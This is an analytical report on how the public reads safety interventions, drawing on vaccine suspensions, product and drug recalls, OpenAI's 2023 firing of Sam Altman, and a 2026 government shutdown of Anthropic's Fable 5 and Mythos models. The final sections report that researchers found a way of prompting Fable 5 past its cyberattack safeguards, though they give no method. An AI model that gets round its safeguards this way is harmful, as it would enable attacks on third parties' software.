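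A trusted reviewer may be able to undo some of the damage. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) compares people in and around Luxembourg who happened to answer a survey just before the European Medicines Agency's announcement with those who answered just after. Willingness to get vaccinated rose by almost 50 points, from about 33 to 82 percent. An increase that large is hard to believe given the 4-point rise in hesitancy across the EU, and the main estimate relies on about 130 people, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 83 points. The direction of the change is more credible than its size. Even so, most governments brought the vaccine back within hours, so people may have been responding to their own government as much as to the agency.

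### Denmark, which never brought the vaccine back

Denmark and Norway did not resume using the vaccine after the European announcement. Norway's public health institute recommended dropping it, but the health ministry appointed an expert commission to investigate further. According to Science Norway, a minister argued that openness about the work, including its problems, helps build trust.

A Danish survey seems to support that view. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* followed 1,491 people from February to late March 2021. Among those not yet offered a shot, 89 percent were willing to accept one both before and after news of the suspension. But Danes rated the AstraZeneca vaccine 5.4 for safety on a scale from 0 to 10, and the Pfizer vaccine 8.3. The researchers had not asked about safety before the suspension, so some of that gap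 may already have existed.

*Public's perspective on COVID-19 adenovirus vector vaccines after thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Buhl, Jacobsen et al., 2024) compared Denmark with five countries that handled the clotting risk differently. Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal changed which age groups or sexes should get the vaccines, Slovenia ruled them out for certain patients, and Latvia let pregnant women switch to another brand for their second dose. In Denmark, 61 percent of participants said the clotting news had changed their willingness to take the AstraZeneca or Johnson & Johnson vaccine, the highest share of the six countries. But fewer than 30 percent of Danish participants said they were less willing to get COVID-19 shots in future, compared with 52 percent in Slovenia and 69 percent in Latvia.

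Buhl and colleagues suggest that the way national authorities reacted and communicated made the difference, but their survey can't show this, or that openly dropping a suspect vaccine protects trust in the others. They asked people in 2022 to remember how they had felt the year before. Each country recruited participants in its own way, and 44 percent of the Latvian participants were unvaccinated. The authorities differed in what they did as well as in how they explained it, so the survey can't separate the two effects, and nobody measured how good the explanations were. Above all, Danes trust their institutions more than almost anyone in the world, and probably would have forgiven a clumsier response.

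*Disparities and effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine policies in three representative European countries*, which looks at Denmark, Germany and Bulgaria, argues that mistrust could grow when countries respond differently to the same safety problem. Similarly, if one government suspends an AI model and another leaves it running, people may reasonably ask what one of them knows that the other does not.

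### Whether a pause proves that the system works

Officials presented the Johnson & Johnson pause as a success. When it ended, the FDA's acting head, Janet Woodcock, said that safety monitoring had worked as designed. According to *Public confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine has dropped* (Mukherjee, 2021), the White House had begun promoting polls that showed a rise in confidence the day after the pause began. In May its COVID-19 coordinator, Jeffrey Zients, said research showed that overall confidence in the vaccines had increased after the pause.

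Jacobson rated that claim half true. The main poll behind it found that 40 percent of people were more likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier, but much else had happened in that month. An Axios/Ipsos poll better supports the officials on a narrower point. Of the 91 percent who had heard of the pause, 88 percent called it a responsible decision. Many people evidently approved of the agencies' decision while thinking less of the vaccine.

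Officials can reasonably argue that a system that picks out six cases among 6.8 million doses is sensitive, and that anyone who doubted regulators were watching has reason to trust them more. But the same six cases also show that millions of people had taken the vaccine before anyone warned them of the risk. When Salmon and colleagues gave people a short description of the safety problem and asked how it affected them, the answers depended heavily on whether people already trusted the CDC.

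| Reported effect of the information | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| More willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine | 44% | 13% |
| Less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine | 22% | 64% |
| More trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 47% | 19% |
| Less trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 13% | 52% |

The two-actor model allows for this pattern, in which people who disagree about the actor read the same facts and move in opposite directions. The figures probably exaggerate the divide, because they come from direct questions about change, and people who dislike the CDC may use any question about it to say so. Rural and Republican respondents were also more likely than others to say that the information put them off vaccination. So even a well-explained suspension can widen existing divisions.

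Across the whole sample, 34 percent said they trusted safety monitoring more, 40 percent said nothing had changed, and the remaining quarter or so presumably trusted it less. That fits the message experiments by Petersen and colleagues, in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks raised trust but lowered acceptance. Still, Absolutely Maybe concludes that too few studies measured trust in regulators to settle the question.

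The "system works" argument also relies on evidence that the public can see. The agencies could point to a number of cases, a public vote and a new warning label. An official who says an unexplained AI shutdown proves that oversight works has no comparable evidence to show, and can persuade only people who already trust the overseers.

### Two precautions in the summer of 1999

Thimerosal is a preservative containing mercury that manufacturers used in several childhood vaccines. In 1999 the FDA added up the mercury that infants could receive from their shots and found that, for some children, the total exceeded one of three federal safety guidelines. Those guidelines were for methylmercury, but the body turns thimerosal into a different compound, ethylmercury. Scientists knew little about whether the amounts in vaccines could do harm.

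In July the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service issued a joint statement calling for vaccines without thimerosal. They also advised doctors to delay the first hepatitis B shot from birth until 2 to 6 months of age for babies whose mothers did not carry the virus. By mid-September the FDA had licensed a hepatitis B vaccine without thimerosal, and a second statement told hospitals to resume vaccinating newborns. The quick reversal may have disrupted vaccination in unexpected ways, according to *Variation in hepatitis B immunization coverage rates associated with provider practices*.

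Some hospitals went further than the statement asked. The vaccine researcher Paul Offit later wrote that about 10 percent of hospitals stopped giving any newborns the hepatitis B vaccine, even those at high risk, and that a three-month-old in Michigan whose mother carried the virus died of the disease. Some hospitals may have dropped the exception for babies of infected mothers because people with only a vague idea of the danger can't easily judge which exceptions matter.

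The precaution also continued after it had served its practical purpose. Campaigners who argued that mercury in vaccines caused autism could ask why the authorities would remove a harmless ingredient. In 2004 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reviewed the evidence and rejected a link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promoted the theory for years, and in 2025, as health secretary, he approved removing thimerosal from the remaining American flu vaccines that contained it.

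The 1999 statement was only partly responsible for this. Andrew Wakefield's discredited paper linking autism to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which never contained thimerosal, had appeared the year before. But the statement gave campaigners an official action to cite, and later studies could not undo it. This is probably the clearest historical example of people inferring danger and continuing to believe in it despite the evidence against it.

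The same summer, American officials suspended RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. They had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. A national study then found that the vaccine raised the risk in the two weeks after a dose, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. There was about 1 extra case per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October, according to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*.

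The risk from RotaShield, an earlier rotavirus vaccine, was roughly 50 times the rate of clotting reported for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. When the FDA licensed a new rotavirus vaccine in 2006, researchers worried that parents would remember RotaShield, and *A qualitative assessment of factors influencing acceptance of a new rotavirus vaccine* investigated this concern. But RotaShield never became a rallying point on the scale of thimerosal.

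One likely reason is that the published evidence showed what the injury was, how often it happened and which product caused it, so a safer replacement could address the objection. But the hazards also differed. Intussusception appears within days and doctors can diagnose it, whereas autism emerges gradually and at about the age when children get many of their shots. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of good evidence from the effect of a hazard that is easy to check. Most AI risks are hard to check, like the autism claim, because people can't readily see whether a withdrawn model would have caused harm.

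### The dispute over masks

Mask advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic led to a different accusation, that officials gave the public one reason while acting on another. In February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying masks, saying that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. In April the CDC began recommending cloth face coverings for everyone.

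Critics said officials had played down the benefits of masks to save supplies for hospitals. They cited an interview that June in which Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said shortages had been a concern. Fauci and other officials replied that their advice had followed the evidence. By April they knew more about how people without symptoms spread the virus, and cloth masks would not take supplies from hospitals.

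Adams had mentioned the mask shortage in the original message. But as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out in March 2020, people found it hard to believe that masks were useless to them but essential for nurses. When someone has both a safety reason and a practical reason for a decision, explaining at the start how much each mattered leaves less for critics to expose. A company that holds back an AI model because it is both risky and too expensive to run would be wise to give both reasons.

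### How far one suspension spreads

The 2021 suspensions hurt confidence in the suspended vaccine far more than confidence in vaccination generally. If AI is similar, a well-explained shutdown of one model could make many people think that model is dangerous without much changing their view of AI risk in general.

As with the warnings about persuasive chatbots, people in 2021 could keep their worry from spreading partly because officials named the problem and the vaccine. After an unexplained AI shutdown, worry might spread further, or people might see it as one company's problem. The vaccine studies can't show which would happen, because every government in them that stopped a vaccine gave a reason.

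Unlike Americans and most Europeans, South Africans had no other vaccine to turn to when the American agencies called for a pause in the use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Their government was giving that vaccine to health workers, having already decided against AstraZeneca because of doubts about how well it worked against the local variant. South Africa paused too, and its program lost two weeks just as a large wave of infections was beginning. Its experience may be the best available guide to how people would react to losing an AI system they can't replace, but Absolutely Maybe found no study of the consequences there.

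## Product and medicine recalls

Market data record how people spend and invest after a safety scare, which avoids one weakness of the vaccine polls, where many people reported a change of mind that the daily data did not show. After a recall, researchers can check whether shoppers avoid similar products and whether investors sell shares in the companies that make them. But a drop in sales is only an indirect measure of whether people believe a product is dangerous, because they may also stop buying it out of annoyance or because it is unavailable.

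### How a recall works

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household goods. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) describes the recall procedure, based on an agency representative's account from 2008. An investigation starts with a customer's complaint or the agency's own checks. If the agency confirms a problem, it writes to the company to begin a recall. A company that learns of a serious defect in its own product must report it within 24 hours.

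The recall notice lists the product, the maker or importer, the number of units, the hazard and any known injuries. It also covers where and when shops sold the item and what owners should do with it.

Every toy recall that Freedman and colleagues examined was officially voluntary. The agency has to go to court to force a recall, and its representative could not think of a toy recall in the past year that had required this. She also could not think of a manufacturer that had recalled a product before anyone had confirmed a violation. Companies therefore usually agree to a "voluntary" recall after the agency has found something wrong.

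The distinction is also unclear for medicines. Merck voluntarily withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after studies linked it to heart attacks. Pfizer's withdrawal of a similar drug, Bextra, in 2005 also counts as voluntary, although the FDA had asked for it.

### Lead paint at Christmas

In 2007 the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 212 recalls of toys and other children's products, according to Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012). Lead was the hazard in about half of that year's toy recalls, and nearly all the recalled toys came from China. In a Harris poll that October, 91 percent of American adults had heard about the recalls and 33 percent said they would buy fewer toys that Christmas.

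To find out whether the recalls reduced sales of other toys, Freedman and colleagues bought data on infant and preschool toys from a market research firm that tracks the purchases of more than three million consumers. They focused on October to December, when about half of toy sales occur. Shops had already stopped selling 78 percent of the recalled toys, and they removed the rest, so any drop in sales had to come from toys that had not been recalled.

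The researchers used difference-in-differences, as in the European vaccine comparison. They compared year-to-year changes in each maker's sales of each type of toy, based on whether a recall had included that type or anything else the maker sold. Sales of the affected types fell by about 30 percent relative to the same maker's other toys, although this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

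Makers with no recalls also sold about 25 percent fewer toys than in 2005. Adding up the published coefficients gives a similar drop from 2005, about 24 percent, for the recalled makers' affected types of toy, while sales of their other toys roughly held steady. Freedman and colleagues suggest that large companies such as Mattel may have promoted their unaffected lines, or that shoppers did not know which company made which toys.

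The industry-wide drop is less certain than the differences between types of toy, because there was no unaffected toy industry to compare with. Book sales were flat and video game sales rose that year, so a weak economy is probably not the whole explanation. But household spending on a broader category of toys and games went up, and some parents seem to have bought fewer but more expensive toys.

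### Why blameless makers lost sales

Suppose one of the 100 toys in a shop has lead paint. Parents who can spot it will avoid that toy and buy the others as usual, but for those who can't, every toy carries the same small risk, which they can reduce only by buying fewer toys. Parents can't see lead in paint, and its effects on a child appear years later. They also had little chance of avoiding the factories involved, since over 95 percent of the infant and preschool toys on sale came from China.

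Two of the biggest recalls show how much depends on whether buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones. RC2 recalled 1.7 million wooden trains and accessories from the Thomas the Tank Engine range. Other companies' Thomas vehicles were not part of the recall but looked much like the recalled trains, and their Christmas sales fell by 16 percent, compared with 6 percent for other companies' vehicles without the Thomas name. When Mattel recalled figures of the cartoon character Dora the Explorer, sales of rival companies' Dora products rose by more than 40 percent once the researchers adjusted for sales earlier in the year. Those products included umbrellas and a toy kitchen, which were easy to tell apart from the recalled figures.

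Fear spread much less from one vaccine to the others in 2021 than it did from recalled toys to other toys, although officials named the hazard in both cases. Vaccine recipients knew which brand they were getting, but toy buyers had no way to know whose paint was safe. So it also matters whether people can tell which other products share the problem.

### Painkillers after Vioxx

In *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*, Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013) examined what happened to prescriptions for other painkillers when Merck withdrew Vioxx. They used prescriptions paid for by Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes. Vioxx was one of three COX-2 inhibitors on the market, a class of drugs that are easier on the stomach than older painkillers such as ibuprofen.

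After adjusting for earlier trends, Collins and colleagues estimated that prescriptions for Bextra fell by 52 percent, while those for Celebrex rose by about 16 percent and those for the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen rose by nearly 9 percent. The FDA strengthened its warnings about Bextra that December, which probably explains part of the drop. Total use of these painkillers declined, and the researchers suspect that some patients overreacted and gave up drugs that would have helped them.

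The suspicion of Bextra turned out to be reasonable. It was withdrawn six months after Vioxx because of evidence that it also raised the risk of heart attacks, though scientists disputed that evidence. The FDA put its strictest warning on Celebrex at the same time. People who infer from one withdrawal that a whole category is dangerous are sometimes right, especially when the products work the same way.

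Other withdrawals have had mixed effects on competing products. *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (2008), by the economists John Cawley and John Rizzo, covers six classes of medicine. As Collins and colleagues summarize it, patients used less of the remaining drugs in most classes, but more of the competing heartburn and cholesterol drugs. Cawley and Rizzo argue that rivals are more likely to gain when the safety problem is unique to the withdrawn drug. The public could make that distinction after an AI safety intervention only if it knew what the problem was.

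### When investors punish early action

Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) studied CPSC recalls between 1996 and 2007 using an event study, which compares a company's share price with what the wider market's movements would predict. Proactive recalls, in which the company acted early, hurt share prices more than passive ones did. They suggest that investors assume a company would not act so quickly unless the problem was serious. On this account, people with money at stake also make the danger inference.

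A company that acts before anyone is hurt may therefore see its shares fall because the action looks like an admission of fault, and the prevention paradox leaves it with no injuries to point to in its defense. This may tempt managers to wait. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), reviewing research on recalls, note that managers may suppress voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent and hurting their job prospects.

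The penalty may not last, and it may not exist in every country. The Marketing Science Institute's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value* summarizes an analysis of 280 recalls, which found that starting a recall voluntarily was among the best strategies for a company's long-term value. Well-run companies may be more likely to do this, so candor may not explain their later success. Research on listed companies in China has found that passive recalls hurt share prices more than proactive ones, but the evidence is thin, and *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction* covers only 29 recalls.

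Investors don't always react as soon as a recall is announced. Shares in toy makers with recalls fell by 26 percent between late May and the end of 2007, and shares in other toy makers fell by 8 percent. Yet Freedman and colleagues found almost no average effect on share prices in the two days after an announcement. Investors seem to have decided gradually that the whole industry had a problem.

Share prices are a poor guide to what the public believes about a hazard, since investors care about profits. Investors may also react differently when a company holds back an AI model than when it recalls a toy. A toy that is too dangerous to sell is worthless, but a model withheld for the same reason may suggest that the company is ahead of its rivals.

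### How much openness did for Tylenol

In the fall of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, which owned Tylenol, recalled 31 million bottles. Tylenol's market share fell from 37 to 7 percent and was back to 30 percent a year later, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). Business schools and public relations firms often cite the case as proof that openness is good for business.

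*The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) reports that the company's chairman, James Burke, wanted a national recall, but the FBI and the FDA at first advised against it. The FBI thought it would encourage the poisoner, and the FDA thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. The FDA changed its position after an apparent copycat poisoning in California.

Johnson & Johnson was unusually frank with reporters. It first told them it kept no cyanide on its premises. It then discovered that a quality laboratory used some, and admitted this the next morning. Moore thought its openness made up for any loss of credibility.

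The company's polling, however, suggests that credibility was not the main obstacle to Tylenol's recovery. Among Tylenol users, 87 percent understood that the maker was not to blame for the deaths, but 61 percent said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again. Half said they were also unlikely to buy the tablets, even though no tablets had been poisoned.

Besides communicating openly, Johnson & Johnson offered to exchange capsules for tablets, designed tamper-resistant packaging, and sent 2,259 salespeople to persuade doctors and pharmacists to recommend the tablets. New packaging rules and a federal anti-tampering law followed, according to WGBH's *Tylenol bottles hard to open for 30 years* (2012). Frequent users had also told the pollsters that they were more inclined to come back than occasional users were. Any of these factors could explain much of the recovery, and there is no comparable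 poisoning in which the company kept quiet, so nobody knows how much of the recovery was due to openness.

The company also had evidence to disclose that it was not to blame. The poisoned capsules came from two factories, in Pennsylvania and Texas, so the poisoner had almost certainly tampered with them after they left the company's control. An AI company that withdraws a model because of a flaw in the model itself can't clear itself of blame this way, however much it discloses.

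Public trust may also have been easier to win back in 1982. Fortune's *The day poisoned Tylenol killed three people* (2024) reports that most Americans then believed the big drug companies had their best interests at heart.

### Do people tire of recalls?

"Recall fatigue" is the idea that people stop paying attention when they hear about too many recalls. People do ignore some recalls. Hallman, Cuite and Hooker (2009) surveyed 1,101 American adults for *Consumer Responses to Food Recalls*. Only about 60 percent said they had ever checked their homes for recalled food, and 12 percent said they had knowingly eaten some. But people may also fail to act on a recall because they never heard of it or assume it doesn't affect food they bought. Evidence of fatigue would have to show that the same people respond less as they hear about more recalls.

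The toy recalls don't fit that pattern. They rose from 38 in 2006 to 82 in 2007, and shoppers were still avoiding toys that December. Freedman and colleagues found no significant difference between investors' reactions to earlier and later recalls, though with only 25 recalls in the analysis they could easily have missed one. These data also cover the months after a sudden wave of recalls, and fatigue might take years to set in.

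Lack of attention was a more obvious problem. Freedman and colleagues detected no fall in sales after recalls mentioned in fewer than ten news articles. Sales of the affected types of toy fell by about half after lead recalls mentioned in more than 100 articles, although all of the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's.

The evidence is better on whether naming the hazard helps people respond sensibly. *Impact of Rofecoxib Withdrawal on Cyclooxygenase-2 Utilization* compares patients taking Celebrex or Bextra after the Vioxx withdrawal with similar patients a year earlier. Those with no signs of heart risk cut their use by 16 to 23 percent, while those with three or more risk markers cut it by 56 percent. Patients and doctors could make that distinction because they knew the danger was to the heart. If Merck had withdrawn Vioxx "for safety" without naming the risk, patients with heart problems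 would have had no more reason to worry than patients with stomach problems.

The comparison does not prove that more people act on a specific notice than on a vague one, because every patient could learn what the hazard was. Naming a danger doesn't guarantee a response. Collins and colleagues note that some studies of FDA label changes and letters to doctors found no significant effect on prescribing, while others found mostly modest declines.

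### Withdrawing an AI model

Like the makers of the recalled toys and painkillers, AI developers use broadly similar methods to build frontier models. Users can't see a dangerous flaw by chatting with a model, just as parents can't see lead in paint. If a company withdraws a model because of a flaw that those methods could cause, people have some reason to suspect its rivals' models too. If the flaw is specific to that model, the rivals should gain customers instead.

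A recall notice usually gives people enough information to guess, at least roughly, which of these is true. When the US government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, people knew which models were affected but not what was wrong with them. The toy and drug recalls all named a hazard, so, like the vaccine studies, they can't show how far worry spreads in such a case.

Toys are also much easier to inspect than AI models. A laboratory could measure the lead in a toy's paint and compare it with the legal limit, which was 600 parts per million in 2007. Anyone who doubted the CPSC could buy the same toy and repeat the test. AI has no equally simple measurement of danger. Once a company has switched off a model, outsiders can test it only if the company lets them, so skeptics have to take much more on trust.

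Recall fatigue matters less when a model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off for everyone at once and nobody has to read a notice or return anything. It matters more for models that people can download, because a developer who discovers a serious flaw can't retrieve the copies and can only ask people to delete them. That request is harder to justify to users who don't know what the flaw is.

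Researchers could still borrow a method from the toy and Vioxx studies. After a model is shut down, they could compare how much people use similar rival models with how much they use dissimilar ones. An increase across all rivals might only mean that people needed a replacement. If people switched to dissimilar models and avoided similar ones, as many Vioxx patients and their doctors seem to have avoided the related drug Bextra, fear of a shared flaw would be the more likely explanation.

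## OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman and the 2026 Anthropic shutdown

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. Both the board and the government said almost nothing about why. Explanations came later, many of them from people who had not made the decisions, so it is possible to trace what different audiences believed as they learned more.

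### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and they could fire the chief executive without asking investors. On November 17, four of the six directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other two directors were Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, who quit the company that day.

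The directors gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." They gave no examples.

On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security. He called it a breakdown in communication. By Monday the board had hired an interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who wrote that he had checked the reasons before taking the job and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Neither man said what Altman had been less than candid about. Bloomberg reported that Shear was prepared to quit if the directors would not document their case.

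By Monday evening more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. They complained that the directors had never given them written evidence. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the firing on Friday but now said he regretted it and signed the letter. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever and two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats.

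OpenAI's staff had financial reasons to revolt besides the board's failure to explain the firing. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the deal looked doubtful without Altman. Microsoft had also promised jobs to anyone who left. So the directors might have lost even if they had published a full list of complaints.

### Blaming safety anyway

Some onlookers took the firing as a sign of danger. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had become a critic of the company, wrote that he was very worried, because Ilya Sutskever would not have acted so drastically unless he thought it necessary. "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke online. The day after OpenAI announced Altman's return, Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board of a discovery that could threaten humanity. A person familiar with the matter then told The Verge that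 the board had received no such warning and that research progress had played no part in the firing.

Others attributed the firing to the directors' beliefs. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Wall Street Journal wrote that a "fervent belief" had split Silicon Valley and fueled the blowup at OpenAI. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI.

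By then a senior executive and the board's choice of chief executive had both said that safety was not the cause. Their denials probably failed to persuade people because they ruled out one explanation without offering another specific one. Readers knew about two directors' affiliations but nothing about the alleged lack of candor, so they used the affiliations to explain the firing.

The two readings of the firing affect belief in AI risk very differently. People who thought Sutskever had seen something terrible had a reason to fear AI more. The other reading, that believers in AI risk had nearly wrecked a valuable company because of that belief, gave people a reason to trust such believers less but gave them no new information about AI.

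### The directors' own account

After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the decision to fire Altman had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work. She gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned a venture fund called the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

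The directors had a long written case against Altman all along. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. According to Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, the directors felt they could not reveal that some of their most detailed evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

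Protecting a source is a respectable reason for secrecy, but it applies to only part of what the directors withheld. They could have said, without exposing anyone, that they found out about ChatGPT on Twitter.

In March 2024, OpenAI's new board published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders could not fully check this explanation either.

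### Was it a safety intervention at all?

People worried about AI risk thought the silence had hurt them considerably. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter that many of them read, sympathized with the directors but argued that by refusing to explain themselves, they had let others shape the public account of events. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety work, told Semafor that the crisis showed the fragility of such voluntary governance schemes. The blogger Scott Alexander complained later that month that Silicon Valley now saw effective altruists as authoritarian bureaucrats.

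Altman's firing and Sam Bankman-Fried's trial both hurt effective altruism's reputation. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, of fraud two weeks before the firing. No one can say how much of the hostility came from the board's failure to explain the firing and how much from the trial.

The directors don't seem to have fired Altman mainly over safety, and Shear, Toner and WilmerHale all support that reading. The firing's failure is therefore limited evidence of how the public reacts to safety interventions. But the firing is hard to separate completely from safety, because a board that can't get accurate information about safety procedures can't tell whether they work. If the directors had said this in November 2023, they could have connected the firing to safety on grounds that people could examine.

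The public's assumptions shaped its beliefs more than the directors' intentions did. When an actor known for worrying about AI risk takes a drastic step without explaining it, people may treat the step as a safety intervention and, if it goes badly, blame the whole AI safety cause.

### Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon

When the US government moved against Anthropic in June 2026, much was already known about how the two sides saw each other. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay in October 2025 arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. That month David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulations that suited it.

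A more serious quarrel concerned military contracts. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk," a designation it had never applied to an American business. A person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label on social media while a Pentagon official was still on the phone with Anthropic discussing terms.

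Anthropic sued. In a preliminary ruling, federal judge Rita Lin blocked the designation and found no legitimate basis for inferring that the company might become a saboteur (Brown, 2026, *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*).

Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that by May the White House was slowly re-engaging with Anthropic because the company's models had become too powerful to ignore. The most powerful was Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at breaking into software. Relations were still strained. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, but the company later told them it had added about 50 more. The government suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the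 National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

The contract dispute had been on front pages for months, while the argument over who could use Mythos had mostly been private. So on the day of the shutdown, there was plenty of public evidence to support a suspicion of political revenge, but very little to suggest a genuine security problem.

### Ninety minutes' notice

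Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could access, but had extra safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks and other harm.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way of prompting the model that got past some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during an unrelated call on June 11. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

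A source at Anthropic told Axios that at about 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that it would not describe further. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models, wherever they lived. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

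In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald based on a copy of the letter. Anthropic's statement that the order gave no specifics is therefore slightly inaccurate, though Lutnick was using the language of the export regulations. Gizmodo points out that he mentioned neither cybersecurity nor Jassy's warning.

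Readers could not learn from the letter what was wrong with Fable 5, why officials acted that day, or what Anthropic could do about it. The order is therefore still a good example of an intervention explained only by a label, although the label was slightly more informative than "national security."

### Everyone explains the order

The government left the order unexplained for only a few hours, but in that time Anthropic, which objected to the order, gave the first public explanation. On the night of the shutdown, the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it explained why it thought the problem was minor.

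Sacks, by then an outside adviser, gave the administration's side on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said a trusted partner had found the flaw and officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

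More reasons leaked over the weekend. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, though it was unclear what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this with the company. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that unnamed officials complained about Anthropic's attitude. One source said the solution might be a change of attitude, so that officials no longer felt dismissed.

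| When | Who gave the reason | The reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Lutnick, in the order | Foreign military intelligence might use the models |
| June 12 | Anthropic | Officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 13 | Sacks | Anthropic would not fix the flaw or withdraw the model |
| June 13 and 14 | Unnamed sources | A China-linked group might have used the bypass |
| June 13 and 14 | Unnamed officials | Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously |

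These reasons could all be true, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could patch a flaw, but that would not change how officials felt. People who trusted the administration could choose the security explanations, and people who distrusted it could cite its own officials' comments to Axios about personalities.

### Who took the order as a sign of danger

Apart from the administration and its allies, few of the commentators quoted at the time concluded from the order itself that Fable 5 was dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* came closest. It argued that Anthropic had judged the model too risky for the public without safeguards, so Fable 5 could be a national security risk if people could easily get around them. But this argument relies on Anthropic's own statements and the reported flaw, so it would hold equally well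 if the government had done nothing.

Anthropic's defense could also have alarmed people. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without any bypass. If so, either the ability was harmless or several companies were already selling something dangerous. Most security experts who commented thought it was harmless, since defenders need to find flaws to repair them. Jassy may have leaned towards thinking it dangerous. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

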